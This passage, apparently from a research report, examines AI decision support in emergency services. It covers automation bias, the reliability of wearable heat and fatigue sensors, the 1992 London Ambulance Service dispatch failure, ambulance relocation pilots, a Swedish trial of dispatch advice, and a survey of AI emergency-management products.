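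Heavy workload adds to the risk. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, cite research in which busy people relied on automation even when they had little trust in it. They also cite a drone experiment in which performance was better when the software asked for consent than when people did everything themselves or when the software acted unless someone stopped it. Asking for approval can therefore work, at least while the operator has few enough requests to consider each one.

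Evidence from actual operations is disputed. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that *Black Box Warfare* cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. If accurate, these reports fit badly with the aversion that *Black Box Warfare* found in its experiments, though people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. However, Kahn and colleagues believe that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

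Laboratory experiments may also overstate how well people review AI advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure, in which people typically decide for themselves before they see the AI's advice. At HQ, officers usually see the plan first, so they may never think of an alternative to compare with it. HQ could ask an officer to name the most urgent target before it displays the plan. This would take seconds, whereas drawing up a complete rival plan would take far too long.

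Checking against separate information is the best-supported remedy for automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. For a rescue plan, a command support officer could call the sector before HQ approves any route close to the hazard. The officer's limited time would then go to assignments where an error could kill someone, while a change of partner between two safe targets would go through unchecked.

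A very reliable planner would make this discipline harder to maintain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If a planner makes one serious mistake in 200 plans, an officer may approve plans for weeks without seeing one, and her service will not know whether she would catch it. The service could find out by adding faulty plans, such as a route through a closed gate, to training exercises and recording how many officers stop them. It would also need to count the sound plans officers reject, since an officer who stopped every plan would catch every planted error.

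## Measuring fatigue and injury in the field

AtomicOrchid gives headquarters exact health scores, but headquarters has to estimate a real firefighter's condition from sensors, tests or her own account. Errors in these estimates can be large enough to change a plan.

### What wears responders down

Hard work produces body heat, and protective clothing traps it. The heart then has to pump extra blood to the skin, which sheds the heat, while still supplying the muscles. Carrying a load takes more energy per step, and carbon monoxide in smoke reduces the oxygen the blood can carry. In *Validity of heart rate derived core temperature estimation during simulated firefighting tasks* (Agostinelli, Linder and colleagues, 2023), thirteen people walked and lifted weights for 40 minutes at 40.6 °C, once in shorts and once in firefighters' jackets and trousers. The gear raised their average heart rate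 from 127 to 141 beats per minute and their average core temperature by about 0.2 °C.

Firefighters also sleep less during long incidents. According to *Sleep Restriction during Simulated Wildfire Suppression*, Australian firefighters work wildfire shifts of up to 15 hours and report sleeping three to six hours a night. The loss may be smaller than they report. A wrist-monitor study of 40 Australian firefighters, summarized in *Non-respiratory health risks and mortality associated with fighting bushfires (wildfires)*, recorded about an hour less sleep on fire days than on other days, though the difference varied widely between people.

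Firefighters seem to maintain much of their physical output when they are hot and short of sleep. In *The Impact of Heat Exposure and Sleep Restriction on Firefighters' Work Performance*, Vincent, Aisbett and colleagues (2017) put 30 firefighters through two days of simulated wildfire work after nights with four hours in bed. Thirteen worked at 33 °C and 17 at 19 °C. Heat made no significant difference to raking, rolling hoses or advancing a charged hose, and everyone could hold a hose still for five minutes. The hot group covered about 11 metres less in one hose task and 41 metres less in another. The study measures the effect of heat on tired people, since nobody slept normally. However, earlier experiments with the same simulation compared four hours in bed with eight and found no difference in physical output. The firefighters set their own pace and drank as much as they liked, which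 a pair carrying a casualty away from a fire may be unable to do.

Attention suffers more. Ferguson, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Fatigue in Emergency Services Operations*, tested 88 volunteer firefighters over three simulated 12-hour shifts, with normal or short sleep and in cool or hot conditions. Reaction speed fell by 0.63 (in the study's units) among those who were hot and short of sleep, by 0.43 among those who were only short of sleep, and by 0.26 among those who slept normally and stayed cool. It did not change significantly among those who slept normally in the heat, an odd result that may be due to the small groups of 13 to 29 people.

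A crew that has slept badly may drag a hose at its usual speed but react late to a falling tree. A planner that represents fatigue only as slower walking would miss these delayed reactions and might choose the crew's most tired member to drive or keep watch.

### Estimating core temperature from heart rate

Researchers measure core temperature with a rectal probe or a swallowed sensor, but neither is practical for routine use at a fire. Many wearable systems estimate it from heart rate instead. The best-known method, ECTemp, predicts each minute's temperature from the recent trend, then corrects the prediction if heart rate is higher or lower than expected at that temperature.

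*Validation of the ECTemp™ algorithm in construction workers* (Lignier, Tourula and colleagues, 2026) compares the algorithm's estimates with readings from swallowed sensors during a summer work shift, and collects results from earlier studies. The table also includes figures from Agostinelli and colleagues, who used a commercial system of the same kind.

| Setting | People | Range containing about 95% of errors |
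|---|---|---|
| Construction, chest strap | 102 | 0.75 °C too low to 0.43 °C too high |
| Construction, smartwatch | 60 | 0.63 °C too low to 0.45 °C too high |
| Simulated firefighting in heat | 13 | 0.58 °C too low to 0.76 °C too high |
| Bomb-disposal suits | 8 | 0.63 °C too low to 0.65 °C too high |
| Farm work | 35 | 0.90 °C too low to 0.62 °C too high |

When the chest strap reads 38.0 °C, the true temperature is probably between 37.6 and 38.75 °C. Safety limits for outdoor workers are often 38 or 38.5 °C, according to *Wearable device-based interventions in heat-exposed outdoor workers*, so the reading cannot show whether a person has passed either one. Lignier and colleagues recommend using the estimate for groups, not individuals. The estimate was also poor at showing when each worker was hottest, and its timing error had a standard deviation of more than two and a half hours. The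 study provides little evidence about dangerous temperatures, because nine in ten workers never went above 38.2 °C.

Published error rates tend to be too low. *Data-driven estimation of core body temperature during physical activity under heat exposure* (Zhao, Li and Bergmann, 2026) re-ran 14 published models on the same two datasets. The standard heart-rate method's reported error was typically 0.21 to 0.41 °C. In the re-run, its error was 0.41 °C for people walking on a treadmill and 0.66 °C for people cycling. The cyclists each did one session in light clothing and one in firefighting gear.

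When used as an alarm for temperatures of 38 °C or more, versions of the method detected between 33 and 72 percent of the high readings in the cycling data. Roughly 15 in every 100 readings in that data were truly high. At that rate, the best version would catch 11 of the 15, miss four and raise 14 false alarms. A different model had an average error of only 0.34 °C on the cycling data but did not detect a single high reading. It still classified 85 percent of readings correctly, because most temperatures were below 38 °C. A fire service that chose its sensor by average error could therefore end up with one that fails to detect high temperatures.

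The estimate also depends on a good heart-rate signal, which a loose watch or some tattoos can disrupt. In *Laboratory comparison of consumer-grade and research-established wearables*, a consumer device read 12 beats per minute too low at high effort. Agostinelli and colleagues cite an earlier test in live-fire training where the estimate was not accurate enough to use.

Recovery is also difficult to track. *Validity of the CORE Wearable Sensor During Internal Cooling Induced by Hyperhydration* reports that a wearable sensor did not register the cooling when resting people drank cold water. A planner using it might keep a firefighter resting after she had cooled down. An error in the other direction, which is more dangerous, can occur when someone with heat stroke collapses. Their heart rate drops when they stop moving, so a temperature estimate based on heart rate can fall while their real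 temperature is still rising.

### Alarms for heat stroke

The US Army's Heat Illness Prevention System tracks temperature and also checks for an unsteady walk, an early sign that heat is affecting the brain. A chest sensor sends data to a phone app, which shows each person's risk as green, yellow or red. Marine recruits at Parris Island have used the system since 2021, according to Task & Purpose's *Army's wearable sensors detect early signs of severe heat injuries*. One app can monitor up to 500 people, according to Army Times' *Wearable device helps predict heat illness during intense training*.

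Army researchers tested the combined alarm on records of 3,422 training runs and marches, during which six soldiers suffered heat stroke. The alarm identified all six at least 3.5 minutes before they collapsed and raised 209 false alarms, about 35 for each real case. The researchers set the threshold after they knew who had collapsed, so the test can't show how many future cases it would miss. Mark Buller, who developed the system, has since told Task & Purpose that his team validated it against 30 cases of heat illness.

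False alarms at this rate are tolerable if each alarm leads only to a quick check. On a march with 150 soldiers, medics would check about nine healthy people. If every alarm meant taking someone off duty, a planner would lose about nine healthy workers.

In Defense One's *New science on heat is changing the future of soldiering* (2026), Lt. Col. David DeGroot, who directs the Army Heat Center, said that wearables still under development could detect heat stroke up to 12 minutes sooner. That would give a crew time to walk out of a building. But Buller's gait alarm works only when people have a regular stride, as on a march or run, so it would be of little use to a firefighter who crawls, climbs and stops to pull a hose.

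### Reaction tests, sleep records and self-report

The psychomotor vigilance test measures attention by asking a person to press a button as soon as a signal appears. Ferguson and colleagues found it the most sensitive of their objective tests, even in a five-minute version. In *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023) studied a three-minute version that air ambulance crews gave themselves during their duty schedule. A crew member failed after 12 errors, counting slow responses and false starts. HQ can use such a test to guide decisions before a shift or between tasks, but responders cannot stop to take it inside a burning building.

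The meaning of a fatigue test result can also depend on what the service compares it with. In *Fatigue risk assessment of a Helicopter Emergency Medical Service crew*, average reaction time rose from 420 to 454 milliseconds over night shifts, the only significant rise on any type of shift. But the night crews started faster than the others and finished about level with them (the other shifts ended at 452 to 467 milliseconds). A planner that used the change in reaction time over a shift would rest the night crew, while one that used a fixed limit would treat all the crews alike.

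Sleep-based models need no test during the incident. *2B-Alert Web 2.0, an Open-Access Tool for Predicting Alertness* (Reifman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a US military model that predicts alertness from a person's sleep and caffeine intake. Its predictions depend on a reliable sleep record, which crews may not provide. In one Canadian study of wildfire crews, only 11 of 21 firefighters consistently kept their diaries and wore their monitors. A model based on sleep and caffeine also leaves out heat and exertion, so it could rate a well-rested firefighter as alert when she is close to collapse.

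Asking people how they feel is much easier, but their answers are a weak guide to their reaction times. Ratings on the seven-point scale used by Ferguson and colleagues, from "fully alert" to "completely exhausted", explained 11.5 percent of the variation in reaction times. Firefighters who slept normally in the heat reported a slightly larger rise in fatigue than those who slept badly in the cool, but only the second group's reactions slowed significantly. Ferguson and colleagues suggest asking the same person repeatedly and looking for changes. Self-report seems to work better for heat. *Potential Links Between Physiological and Perceptual Strain in High Heat Stress* found that people's own ratings identified high physiological strain well, especially in humid conditions.

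Volunteers in these experiments lost nothing by admitting they were tired, but a soldier trying to qualify for an elite course has a reason to hide it. DeGroot names excessive motivation as a risk factor for heat stroke. *Investigating Wearable Sensor Placement for Heat Risk Monitoring of Firefighters* adds that trainees may not recognize their own heat stress. Some of the people most at risk are therefore likely to under-report fatigue and heat stress.

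### Using the estimate in a plan

A planner can use an estimate of fatigue without removing anyone from work. It can start by predicting slower travel. Suppose a pair must cross 100 metres at radiation level 30 in AtomicOrchid, where each player loses 0.6 health points per second. At 1.5 metres per second each loses 40 points, and at 1.2 metres per second each loses 50. The planner might then choose a longer route around the radioactive cloud. The program only needs to update the pair's walking speed from their recent movement, without adding a health variable.

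A limit on time in the hazard needs a safety margin for error in the temperature estimate. To be reasonably sure that nobody exceeds 38.5 °C when the reading may be 0.75 °C too low, the planner would have to withdraw people at 37.75 °C. In Agostinelli and colleagues' simulated firefighting, the average reading in full gear was 37.89 °C, so this rule would withdraw a typical participant. A fixed limit on minutes inside would be less precise but easier to follow, and HQ could shorten it on hot days.

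Ordering people to rest or removing them from duty requires better evidence, because a mistake takes away a worker and may leave a partner idle. *Leveraging wearables to safeguard workers in a hotter climate* warns that using fixed limits on one measurement can lead to people being removed unnecessarily, and that frequent false alarms undermine confidence in the system. A planner could respond to a yellow signal by offering lighter work, and remove the person from duty only after a crew leader or medic has checked them.

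At least one planner has used live measurements of people's bodies. *Automated guidance from physiological sensing to reduce thermal-work strain levels* (2015) describes a program that told people how fast to go on a treadmill. It used a Markov decision process to choose a pace every two minutes from the time, the distance covered and the physiological strain index, which is usually calculated as

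$$5\,\frac{T-T_0}{39.5-T_0} + 5\,\frac{H-H_0}{180-H_0}$$

where $T$ is core temperature, $H$ is heart rate, and $T_0$ and $H_0$ are their resting values. The index runs from 0 to 10. Fourteen fit young people tried to cover five miles in an hour, first at their own pace and later under the program's guidance.

Thirteen of the 14 participants completed the distance without guidance. With guidance, eight finished with significantly lower strain, but the program stopped the other six for exceeding its safety limit. At least five of those six had completed the distance on their own. The test can't show whether the program protected them from overheating or set a pace that suited them badly. The test measured core temperature with swallowed sensors. If core temperature were estimated from heart rate instead, an error of 0.6 °C would shift the strain index by 1.25 points for someone with a resting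 temperature of 37.1 °C, enough to stop some people too early and others too late.

Research on scheduling tired workers more often relies on simulated fatigue. *How to Maximize Efficiency in Systems with Exhausted Workers* (2025) divides workers into exhausted, moderately efficient and most efficient. It proves that a threshold rule allocates work best when only the most efficient workers may receive tasks. When moderately efficient workers may also receive them, the method finds a good allocation, but not necessarily the best one. An incident commander often faces this harder case, because waiting until every crew is fresh would leave casualties without help.

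Officers at headquarters tire too. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person who improves during a warm-up period and then makes more mistakes as decisions accumulate, while software takes over some of the work. In emergency response, this would mean saving a commander's attention for the plans that most need review. The paper simulates human fatigue and assumes that only decisions cause it, so in its model a quiet night spent watching a screen would cause no fatigue.

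### What fatigue does to plan reliability

Even a small drop in each person's performance can make a plan with several stages much less likely to succeed. Suppose each responder completes their part of a stage with probability 0.9. A stage that needs two responders then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and a plan with four such stages succeeds with probability 0.81<sup>4</sup>, or 0.43. If fatigue lowers each responder's probability to 0.8, the plan's probability of success falls to 0.17. A planner that still assumes 0.9 would overstate the plan's reliability by a factor of about 2.5.

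These figures assume that each success or failure is independent of the others, but heat and lost sleep usually affect a whole crew. Suppose that half of all days are hot, and that each responder succeeds with probability 0.98 on cool days and 0.82 on hot ones. The average is still 0.9, but the plan succeeds 85 percent of the time on cool days and 20 percent on hot days, or 53 percent overall. This is higher than the 43 percent calculated under independence because failures cluster on the same days. However, a planner that used the average on a hot day would predict a 43 percent chance of success, more than twice the true chance.

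A spare responder helps a lot, especially if she can replace either partner. The table shows the chance of completing all four tasks, again assuming that failures are independent.

| Team for each task | Each person succeeds 90% of the time | Each person succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 43% | 17% |
| Two people and a spare for one role | 63% | 35% |
| Two people and a spare for either role | 89% | 64% |

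The calculation assumes that a person who fails at one task can try again at the next. If failure means an injury that ends her work, a team of three can lose only one person and still fill both roles, and the chance of success falls from 89 to 73 percent. A spare also helps less when everyone is exposed to the same heat. In the example with hot and cool days, a spare for either role raises the overall chance of success from 53 to 85 percent, a smaller gain than the earlier rise from 43 to 89. HQ would do better to bring in someone who has been resting in the shade than someone who has worked beside the tired pair all day.

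Spares also reduce the number of tasks a group can do at once. Eight responders can form four pairs, but only two teams of three, with two people left over. A commander may reasonably prefer four pairs, though each is less reliable, when many casualties need help immediately and another team can retry a failed rescue. The case for spares is stronger when tasks must be done in sequence and one failure ruins everything after it.

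### Who may see the readings

*Ethics in Design and Implementation of Technologies for Workplace Health Promotion* describes a project in which a fire department wanted its captains to monitor crews' temperatures through in-ear sensors to help protect them from heat stroke. Firefighters had no time to watch their own readings, and feedback could have distracted them. But the project's researchers understood the law to bar an employer from asking workers for access to such personal data, even for their safety. The department's duty to protect its crews therefore conflicted with its duty to protect their privacy.

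For *Ethical Use of Wearable Device Data in Occupational Settings* (2025), Topazian, Wec and colleagues interviewed 65 firefighters, union representatives and fire service leaders in the United States. Leaders were optimistic about using wearable data to protect crews, while firefighters worried about their autonomy, privacy and jobs. FireRescue1, a trade publication, reports that firefighters supported wearables in training but were concerned about their use at live incidents, where an AI planner would need the data. Interviews with people who volunteered to take part can explain these objections but can't show how common they are among firefighters.

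The two sides largely agreed on safeguards, such as removing names from the data, giving firefighters access to their own records and banning punitive use. Removing names works for injury research, but planning requires identifying which medic needs rest.

Crews also have reason to fear that a normal reading will be used against them. In a news report carried by Medical Xpress (2024), Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that a boss could refuse a worker's request for a break because her heart rate was not elevated. A normal reading is poor evidence that somebody is safe, because the standard method missed 28 to 67 percent of high temperatures in the cycling data. A service could let a reading trigger a break but never cancel one that a firefighter has requested.

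The same news report includes advice that employers let workers opt out, collect only necessary data and delete it within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit would suit a heat alarm, which needs data only from the current shift. A sleep-based model needs several nights of records, so a service that followed the advice would have to leave those records with the firefighter and receive only the resulting alertness score.

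The planner could receive even less data, perhaps only whether a person is available, fit for light work or due a rest. A medic or crew leader would see the measurements behind that status. HQ could then avoid the worst assignments, but it would not know whether the problem is heat or lost sleep, which call for different tasks. A firefighter who fears being stood down and losing shifts over a red signal can still loosen her watch strap, and HQ may then unknowingly plan around a false reading.

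## Dispatch and command software in service

In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service gave a computer program most of the work of choosing which ambulance to send. The program needed an accurate record of every vehicle at every moment, which the service could not supply, and the control room abandoned the full version within two days. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the failure in detail, based on evidence from managers, control staff, crews and suppliers.

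### From paper forms to automatic proposals

The service covered about 600 square miles and took 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day. Under the old method, a call taker wrote the details on a form, a conveyor belt carried it across the control room, and an allocator responsible for one of three divisions chose an ambulance. Allocators relied on notes about each vehicle and on what the radio operator heard from crews. Ambulance stations could also decide which of their vehicles to send.

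In the new design, the call taker typed in the details and the program proposed the nearest available ambulance. It took each vehicle's position from a tracking system and each crew's status from buttons the crew pressed on a terminal. If the ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance at once. Only the remaining calls went to an allocator.

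This nominally kept a human in the loop for every dispatch, but a call taker who doubted one of the program's proposals had little to check it against. The control room now used only those proposals, covered all of London at once and kept no paper records. Managers had also separated the allocators from the radio operators.

Crews and stations also lost discretion, as managers had intended. Managers considered the stations' power to choose a vehicle outdated and expected impartial software to end it. Crews now worked farther from their home stations, often in areas they did not know, and had less voice contact with the control room. They could still take a different vehicle or fail to report their status, and the program worked poorly when they did. The inquiry team thought managers had been "misguided or naive" to believe that a computer system could change such habits by itself.

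### Two days in October and a crash in November

Managers had wanted the whole system running by 8 January 1992, about five months after they signed the main contract. Consultants had advised them to allow 19 months even for a ready-made package. When the service missed its deadline, it introduced the system in pieces. Until October, allocators chose the ambulances themselves or could override the program.

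At 7 am on 26 October, the service switched to the full version in one step. The software had 81 known faults, 46 of them serious enough, on the service's own scale, to worsen service to patients. By the afternoon of 27 October, staff were choosing ambulances themselves again, though they still used the computer to take calls and send instructions. Shortly after 2 am on 4 November, this partial system locked up as well, and staff went back to paper.

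The November crash happened because of some code that a programmer had accidentally left in three weeks earlier. The code used up a little memory every time an ambulance was sent out, until none remained. The backup computer did not take over because the supplier had set it up only for the full, paperless version of the system.

The October failure is more relevant to planning agents because the program worked as its designers intended, but with wrong information.

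### How the errors multiplied

The information was wrong for many reasons. Radio messages failed in black spots and when too many crews logged on at the start of a shift. Some crews forgot to press the status buttons during a difficult incident, and others gave up after repeated failures. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to, or answered a call that the program had assigned to another crew.

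The program then made poor choices, sending a distant ambulance when a nearer one was free or sending two to the same patient. It had fewer ambulances to assign because it listed some free ones as busy. When a crew's status reports arrived out of order, the program put calls the crew had already answered back on the waiting list. It also produced exception messages, which were warnings that staff had to resolve by hand. Unresolved messages generated more messages, and the list grew until entries scrolled off the top of the screen.

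A hypothetical example shows why the system could work early in the morning and fail later. Suppose that wrong records produce 10 exception messages an hour, each unresolved message produces two more an hour, and staff can clear 30 an hour. With five messages waiting, 20 new ones arrive each hour and staff catch up, but with 15 waiting, 40 arrive and the queue grows. The queue grows whenever more than ten messages are waiting, so a brief rush of calls could create a backlog that staff never clear.

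Several other effects made the London queue worse. The program slowed down as its lists grew, and it took longer to find an ambulance when the available ones were farther away. At one stage, staff cleared the exception list to speed up the program, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. People rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and average ringing times peaked at about ten minutes on 26 October. Crews who arrived late faced angry members of the public, and their frustration may have led them to report their status less carefully and so added more errors.

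Managers had also told staff to keep radio conversation to a minimum. More instructions then reached the terminals, an improvement by that measure, but without voice contact nobody corrected the wrong ones.

### What the inquiry concluded

Managers suggested that the two days had been unusually busy, but the inquiry team found that the service had carried fewer patients than on an average October day. After adjusting for repeat calls, the team put the number of calls only 6 percent above average. The delays caused most of the apparent extra demand.

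Managers also blamed crews for deliberately misusing the equipment. According to The Independent, the opposition politician David Blunkett said that, five days before the computer crashed, a health minister had called the problems "behavioural rather than technical". The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence of misuse and concluded that misuse could have been just one of many causes. The control room's records did not distinguish a crew that refused to press a button from one whose message had failed in a black spot.

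The team still supported automation, but introduced in stages over up to four years. It recommended starting with call taking, then giving human allocators reliable information on vehicles, and only later testing the program's suggestions. Call takers would send ambulances on the program's suggestion only once everyone had complete confidence in it.

Press reports linked the October failure to as many as 20 deaths, and a trade union stated that the untested computer had directly led to patients dying, but neither established that anyone died because of the software. The inquiry team replied that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for a death in any of them. This does not rule out deaths caused by the delays, because coroners' courts examine only some deaths and the 26 cases cover a period that began almost a year before the failure.

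### Finding the nearest ambulance

London later introduced software with a more limited role. *Data for Ambulance Dispatch* (Drake, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) describes Geotracker, which helps control-room staff make dispatch decisions. One of its functions, Active Area Cover, is meant to keep ambulances spread across the city.

More recent results provide little evidence about the effect of such tools. Clinical Services Journal's *London Ambulance Service achieves fastest response times for sickest patients* reports that in August (apparently 2025), crews reached the most critically ill patients in 6 minutes 40 seconds, the fastest time since April 2022. The service had begun using AI to free up clinicians' time, but it had also kept more vehicles on the road and had more paramedics treating patients by phone.

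Sending the closest free ambulance is still a widespread dispatch rule, according to *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a research review. To apply it, a program must estimate travel times, and general navigation software does this badly for ambulances. *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* (2026) compared Google Maps estimates with dispatch records from Skåne in southern Sweden. On emergency trips, ambulances travelled about 46 percent faster than the estimates implied, and on routine trips they travelled 13 percent faster.

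If Google Maps gives 15 minutes for an emergency trip, an ambulance would therefore take about 10. Under London's 1992 rule, a program using the 15-minute estimate would have passed the call to an allocator, although the ambulance could arrive within the 11-minute limit. An error that affected every estimate equally would not change which ambulance is nearest. But the Skåne study found that travel times also varied with place and time of day, and those differences can change which ambulance would arrive first.

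### Moving ambulances before anyone calls

Software can also recommend where free ambulances should wait. *Ambulance Dispatch Center Pilots Proactive Relocation Policies to Enhance Effectiveness* (van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a 12-week test of this in 2015 in Flevoland, a Dutch ambulance region. An arrow on the dispatcher's screen showed which ambulance to move and where. Dispatchers made the final decision, but they had to follow the recommendation unless they had information that the program lacked.

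One of the two methods in the pilot calculates how much an extra ambulance would add to the coverage of each area. Suppose that an area accounts for a share $d$ of all emergencies, that $k$ free ambulances could reach it in time, and that each is busy with probability $q$. The chance that at least one is available is $1-q^k$, so the $k$th ambulance adds

$$d\,(1-q)\,q^{k-1}$$

For example, suppose $q$ is 0.3, a town has 40 percent of the region's emergencies and a village has 10 percent. If the village has no ambulance within reach, sending one adds 0.07. Sending a second ambulance to the town adds 0.084, but sending a third adds only 0.025. The program would therefore give the town two ambulances before sending one to the village. The calculation assumes that ambulances are busy independently of each other, which is least realistic after a major accident, when many are busy at once.

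The other method assigns penalties to slow response times and can move two ambulances in a chain. The pilot alternated between the two.

| | Earlier in 2015 | Weeks 36–38 | Weeks 40–42 | Weeks 44–46 | Weeks 48–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent calls reached within 15 minutes | 94.4% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| Urgent calls | 579 | 596 | 619 | 668 | 682 |
| Ambulance relocations | 422 | 480 | 353 | 360 | 328 |

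The figures for earlier in 2015 are averages for a three-week period. Crews reached about 82 of the pilot's 2,565 urgent calls late, compared with about 144 if the earlier rate had continued.

Dispatchers followed every recommendation in the first three weeks, and crews complained about being moved too often. The researchers then changed the program so that it no longer recommended moves with only a small benefit. Crews were relocated less often than before the program was introduced, and they still arrived on time more often. Following every recommendation had exposed a fault in the program, which gave too little weight to the burden that moves placed on crews.

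van Buuren and colleagues do not give a compliance rate for the later weeks, but they explain why dispatchers ignored recommendations. The program did not ensure that crews would be back at their home station when their shift ended, and it did not account for legal limits on working hours during long shifts. Sometimes a dispatcher also knew that a crew would soon be needed to transport another patient. One common solution was to move a different ambulance from the same station whose crew had more time left. Dispatchers could therefore follow the purpose of the advice while changing the crew, much as mission command asks subordinates to do.

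The pilot had no control group, so the improvement may have other causes. On-time arrivals in the region had already risen from 92 percent in 2010 to 94 percent in 2014. Dispatchers had also sometimes been unable to see all the available ambulances before, and the new screen showed them on one map, which might have helped even without the arrows. Still, Flevoland and several other ambulance services adopted the software permanently.

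*Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a research review, reports that studies of moving ambulances in this way often find average response times 10 to 20 percent shorter than with fixed stations. Where these figures come from simulations, a real service should expect a smaller improvement, because the simulations don't account for crews finishing their shifts or dispatchers skipping moves.

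*Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) provides a more direct measure of compliance, from a bus service where software adjusted departure times to keep buses evenly spaced. Drivers left within 45 seconds of the instructed time on only 28 of 80 trips. They complied less when the instructed time was further from the timetable, and those who did not comply tended to leave closer to the scheduled time. The agency's emphasis on punctuality probably explains part of this. Emergency crews may also comply less if a planner's instructions conflict with the standards their service judges them on.

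### Choosing which patient goes first

The most informative figures on how often emergency dispatchers follow a program's advice come from a randomized trial in two Swedish regions. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied moments when one ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. A program estimated each patient's risk from the caller's answers, the nurse's notes and details such as age. In a randomly chosen half of cases, it marked the patient at highest risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and decided whom to help first.

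When crews reached the patients, they measured vital signs such as pulse and breathing, which gave each patient a standard severity score. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance had gone to the patient with the highest score or to one tied for it.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Situations analysed | 585 | 660 |
| Dispatcher chose the program's patient | 54.0% | 80.9% |
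| Correct decisions | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

The advice clearly changed what dispatchers did, unlike the cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time, so the advice nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance. The improvement in correct decisions was only just significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed in their treatment of missing data could make it non-significant. Dispatchers also decided faster with the advice, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

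Dispatchers overruled the program's advice in 19.1 percent of cases. If they had always followed it, 72.2 percent of decisions would have been correct instead of 68.3 percent. The difference came entirely from the overruled cases, so in those cases the dispatchers' choices were correct about 20 percentage points less often than the program's advice.

This does not mean that dispatchers should lose the right to overrule software. Before using the program, they had to exclude cases in which the patient's location mattered to the decision or the patient was, for instance, outdoors in the cold. In such cases a person is likely to have useful information that the program lacks. The remaining decisions were mostly judgements of medical risk over the phone, which the program made somewhat better. The compliance rate would probably have been lower if the trial had included every decision.

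The program also labelled each recommendation as high or low confidence. It was right 78.5 percent of the time when confidence was high and 67.4 percent when it was low, but dispatchers followed both kinds of advice almost equally often, in 81.7 and 80.3 percent of cases respectively. Spangler and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had always followed high-confidence advice and used their own judgment in the other cases, 71.8 percent of decisions would have been correct. That is almost as good as following all the advice, and dispatchers would have kept control of about half the cases.

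A label may have too little detail to be persuasive. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, dispatchers of specialist medical teams said that if software suggested a dispatch, they would want to see the intermediate steps they would have taken themselves. Some of their final decisions also depend on sound or video from the scene, which a program working from typed notes would miss.

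Compliance in the Swedish trial showed no clear change over almost four years. The best estimate was a 2 percent monthly fall in the odds of compliance, but the data were also compatible with no change. A decline at that rate would reduce the odds by about 60 percent over 46 months, so a service should keep measuring compliance after the first year. Dispatchers showed no sign of resenting the advice. More comparisons ended up in the group where the program showed its recommendation, and the researchers suspect that dispatchers sometimes repeated a comparison when the recommendation was hidden.

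### Wildfires and the armed forces

Planning software for wildfire crews is still at the research stage, so it has no comparable service record. Ladris's evacuation planner is the product closest to operational use.

Planning software is further along in military exercises such as DASH 3 than in disaster relief. Simulated battles do not show how often a relief unit would follow the software's plans, or whether those plans would get help to people sooner.

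An ambulance service makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times a day, in a familiar area, and soon learns when the ambulance arrived. A wildfire commander makes fewer and more varied decisions, and may never learn whether another deployment would have saved more houses. Even with complete records, it would take much longer to find out whether wildfire planning software gives good advice than it does for ambulance dispatch software.

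### What is on the market

RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of AI products for American emergency managers. It identified 1,179 products from 717 companies between October 2025 and March 2026. About 53 percent support disaster response, 36 percent recovery and 12 percent preparation. More than 40 percent are general-purpose products not designed for emergencies.

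Most of the products do a narrow part of a job, so an agency would have to combine several to cover all of it. One in five cannot work without another product. Coordination between organizations is one of the clearest gaps in the market, even though a large incident may involve fire, police, medical and military units at once. A planner that can direct only one agency's crews cannot send a medic from one service and a firefighter from another to the same casualty.

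Most products also need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut. 68 percent of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. London's ambulance service had a similar weakness in 1992, when it had no network manager of its own and had to call in its supplier to deal with network problems.

Jensen and colleagues counted 1,179 products that companies offer, mainly from public information, but did not observe which ones agencies use or how well the products work. They conclude from other evidence that most state and local emergency offices are in the earliest stages of adopting AI, with larger and richer places further along. The product count is therefore little evidence of how much emergency work depends on AI.

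The systems in this table differ in how much of the decision they leave to people.

| System | What it provides | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch Duty transcription | Information from fire-service radio | Volunteers decide whether to send an alert | In use in 2026 |
| Geotracker, London | Information on ambulance cover | Control-room staff | In use by 2018 |
| Flevoland relocation software | Recommended ambulance moves | Dispatcher | Adopted after the 2015 pilot |
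| Swedish risk program | Recommended patient | Dispatcher, after consulting nurses | Trial from 2021 to 2024 |
| Ladris Prime | Recommended evacuation orders | Incident Commander | Limited use with partners in July 2026 |
| London's 1992 system | Proposed ambulance, sent directly to the crew once accepted | Call taker, with little means of checking | Full version abandoned after two days |

None of the later systems sends crews orders without a person's approval. The London system came closest to doing so, even though its rules required a call taker to accept each proposal. A buyer therefore needs to ask both whether the product requires a person's approval and what information that person will have.

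### Service records and controlled trials

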